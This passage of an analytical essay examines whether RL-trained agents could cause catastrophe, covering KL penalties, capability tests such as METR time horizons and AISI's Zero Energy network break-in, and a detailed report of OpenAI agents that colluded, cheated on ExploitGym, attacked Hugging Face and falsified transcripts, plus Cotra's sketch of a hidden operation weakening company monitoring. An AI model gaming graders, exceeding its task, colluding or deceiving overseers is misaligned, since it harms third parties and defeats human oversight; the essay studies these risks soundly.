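The silent teacher in the experiment is far from a catastrophe. The experiment shows that a policy can switch to a simple, unwanted pattern with only a small divergence from the base model, but it doesn't show that plans for seizing control of reward are simple enough to need as little divergence. A plan that has to work against human opposition might need many unlikely actions, each adding to the divergence. However, a base model trained on many stories about AI takeovers may not assign a very low probability to the first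 steps.

### What the penalty still does

The penalty does put a limit on rare behaviour. If the base model would cause some outcome once in a billion episodes, the total KL divergence gives the highest probability that any policy could reach:

| Total KL divergence per episode | Highest possible probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 52% |

A policy would reach these figures only if it used all of its allowed divergence on that one outcome, and most training rewards many other changes. But the guarantee is reassuring on its own only if the allowed divergence is very small. Developers often report divergence per token, which can make a large total look small. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over an answer of 10,000 tokens.

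Cohen and colleagues still think it is better to limit KL divergence than total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An outcome that is impossible under the base model stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from it, but a limit on total variation distance doesn't guarantee this.

One proposal would keep the KL limit, which holds the agent close to an imitator of trusted people, but change the imitator. The new imitator would use several plausible explanations of human behaviour and give each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. When the explanations predict different behaviour, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among those used, an agent that stays close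 to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a base model. That is no longer a safe assumption, since developers often drop the penalty when a program checks the answers. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty for R1-Zero but regularly updated the reference model, so the penalty set no fixed limit on how far the policy could move from the base model. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use a penalty for their recent flagship models, or how strong it is.

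## Which of the needed capabilities have agents shown?

An agent can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable enough, whichever algorithm trained it. The arguments for expecting a catastrophe depend on six capabilities, from modelling the source of reward to defeating people who try to stop the agent. Test results up to December 2026 cover some of these well and others hardly at all. More evidence comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

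### Working out the grader

In the grader-gap experiments, o3 acted on what it had read about its grader, but the experiments didn't show how well it could find out such things by itself. Cheating on tests is better evidence of that ability. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its early submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model can evidently investigate how a task is scored, but METR believes that prompts also affect how much a model cheats, so the rate of cheating doesn't measure this ability alone.

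### Long tasks

The cheating also made METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, unreliable. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

METR first estimated in 2025 that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Among more recent models, the doubling time has been closer to four months, which means an eightfold increase in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November with new tasks, including some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),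 some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides a comparison with real work. It estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
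|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough curve through these figures puts the 50 per cent horizon at about two hours in October, up from about 50 minutes in March. Extending the curve to 80 per cent success gives only 10 to 20 minutes in both months. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but the writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He also argues that the chart greatly overstates the length of real research task that AI can handle, partly because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear-cut result. An agent attempting a takeover would probably need the higher reliability, since one mistake could expose it.

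Scores on professional work can also be low. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best scored 12 per cent. They designed the benchmark to be hard, though, so the score is a better measure of the room left for improvement than of what models can do.

None of these figures measures planning directly. An agent can finish a long task by taking short steps and reacting to each result, without the kind of plan Cohen's agent needs.

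### Breaking into a network

Computer networks have the clearest recent results of any channel through which an agent could do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. These results don't show that either model is infallible, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

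The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zero Energy is also the best recent test of whether models seek information deliberately. The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Cohen's agent would need the same experimental skill to investigate its own reward.

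The test has important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. It had automated protection but no security team, so the test provides no evidence that the models could defeat people trying to stop them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same point, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

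### Gaps in the tests

The models in Zero Energy only had to gain control of one part of the network. They didn't have to copy themselves to other machines, obtain computing power or keep running after someone noticed them, so the result doesn't measure self-replication. None of the tests above measures persuasion.

Situational awareness is especially hard to measure. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, so a low score could mean that the model doesn't understand its situation or that it is hiding what it knows. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't always show which is true, as OpenAI found with o3. The July incident gives some idea of these capabilities and of how agents fare against defenders, but it was not a controlled test.

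### The attack on Hugging Face

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board.

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*. The benchmark's creators estimate that the flag can't be retrieved this way in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, so many agents unknowingly started on an impossible task. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. While looking for ways to cheat, some noticed that they shared a software repository with other agents and began leaving messages there.

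About 1,200 agents used the main board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents shared ways to cheat, divided the work into projects and developed rules for claiming tasks and vetoing risky steps. The projects could outlast any single agent. For example, one agent handed its research notes to a successor that had a much larger budget and went on to coordinate hundreds of others.

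The agents sometimes coordinated poorly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

On 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others stopped their other work to join the attack, and about 700 took part in all. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Many agents stopped at the same moment early the next day, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

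### Why the investigators blame the scorer

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they had little use for stolen test answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported before the investigation that the agents seemed to be seeking those answers.

The agents still didn't expect to pass. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automated scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They hoped Hugging Face had records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. One of the main coordinators lost interest in the attack after its assistants failed to find any link to the ExploitGym programs.

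Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer didn't check those records, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the computed flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. This shows considerable skill at investigating a grader, but a poor understanding of their own situation.

The agents also tried to falsify the records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain at least one step where an agent appeared to do one thing but did another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, although people rely on the same records.

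Some agents ran experiments on the scorer that could make them fail their own task, so that other agents could learn from the results. This is the closest real case to Cohen's agent putting paper in front of the camera. Cohen's agent would have the least reason to experiment near the end of its run, but the benefit of these experiments would go to others, so the ExploitGym agents often recruited volunteers who were near the end of their budgets. Many volunteers also believed they had already failed, so they risked little by taking part. The agent that first proposed the experiments removed its own shortly before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

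### What the investigators could not establish

The agreement with OpenAI ruled out investigating how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or what happened after 13 July, when the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from their report.

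The investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't rule out that agents had falsified some records too well for anyone to notice.

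### What the incident suggests about training

OpenAI doesn't name its training algorithm, so the incident isn't direct evidence about policy gradients. The incident's best clue about training is that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. If the runs that used a board scored better, a policy-gradient update would have made agents more likely to look for one again. In July, the agents would then have been repeating behavior they had learned in training. But OpenAI hasn't said whether those runs scored better or whether it discarded them.

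The agents also didn't need old messages to start communicating. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased the previous board, but agents were communicating again within a day of the new runs starting. Something in the model or the situation made them likely to rediscover the idea.

There are several possible explanations for the behaviour, and they can all be partly true.

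One needed capability is reward-seeking. The agents' beliefs about the scorer guided most of their work, and the grader gap is designed to detect this. But their instructions also told them they would fail if they used any method other than the specified flaw, so an agent trying only to pass the test might have done the same. Agents with an impossible task never had to choose between completing it and getting a high score, so the incident doesn't settle whether Turner's prediction is correct.

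Reward-seeking also does little to explain the sacrifices. In GRPO, an agent that fails its own task gets a low score no matter how much it helped others, so training should discourage sacrifice unless the agents share a reward. But one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had collaborated in certain cases during training, which might explain some of the helpfulness.

Ordinary persistence fits the early stages better. OpenAI calls the research model "highly-persistent", and some agents had enough budget to keep trying for days. Training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks may teach it to try everything before giving up. But many of these agents tried to fake a success, whereas an agent that cared about the task itself could have reported that it was impossible.

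Imitation of human text could explain much of the agents' manner. They greeted the board with excitement ("We've found other agents!"), pressed one another to keep promises, and talked about sacrifice for the team. Pretraining text contains many examples of such behavior, and discussions of how to win hacking contests. Reinforcement learning may only have made the agents better at acting out a pattern they had learned from that text.

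Finally, the containment was faulty. The agents could see one another's activity, reach the internet and run for days, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally limit a model's help with hacking. Better isolation would have prevented the attack, but the lack of it doesn't explain why more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in.

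Most plausibly, training made the agents persistent and attentive to scoring, pretraining supplied ways of working together, and poor isolation gave them the opportunity. The incident alone can't show how much each factor contributed, but METR has proposed experiments that could. According to The Decoder, these include running the same models in similar situations, searching the training data for earlier cases, and removing parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes.

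### How close was this to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway from the typical cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In that earlier cheating, a single agent might edit a test or open a file of answers. She thought the July agents had moved a long way from this in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness.

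Cotra argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, they could come to control the company and the development of future AI, on which governments and armies might by then depend. Cotra expected agents to be capable of starting such an operation within about six months, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

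The best reason to discount her estimate is that the agents were only trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they would have sought control of a company once they had passed. They also weren't trying hard to hide from people. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working, then waited.

"Half of the way" is also hard to interpret, because the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones already taken. If Cotra's path has five more steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all five is about 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, and success at the first steps might make the later ones nearly certain. But weak isolation made the July attack much easier than a long secret operation would be inside a company that was looking for one.

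However, OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents already had the beginnings of a way to falsify their records, which they could have used to mislead human investigators. In May 2026, METR described 44 earlier incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, faking results or covering their tracks. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks.

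Cotra's forecast depends on capabilities continuing to improve very quickly, and later evidence mostly supports that assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack but failed every run of Zero Energy, which two newer models solved repeatedly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the development of new models. Its main result, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Faster progress at well-defined tasks also doesn't guarantee faster progress in judgement, which a long secret operation would need.
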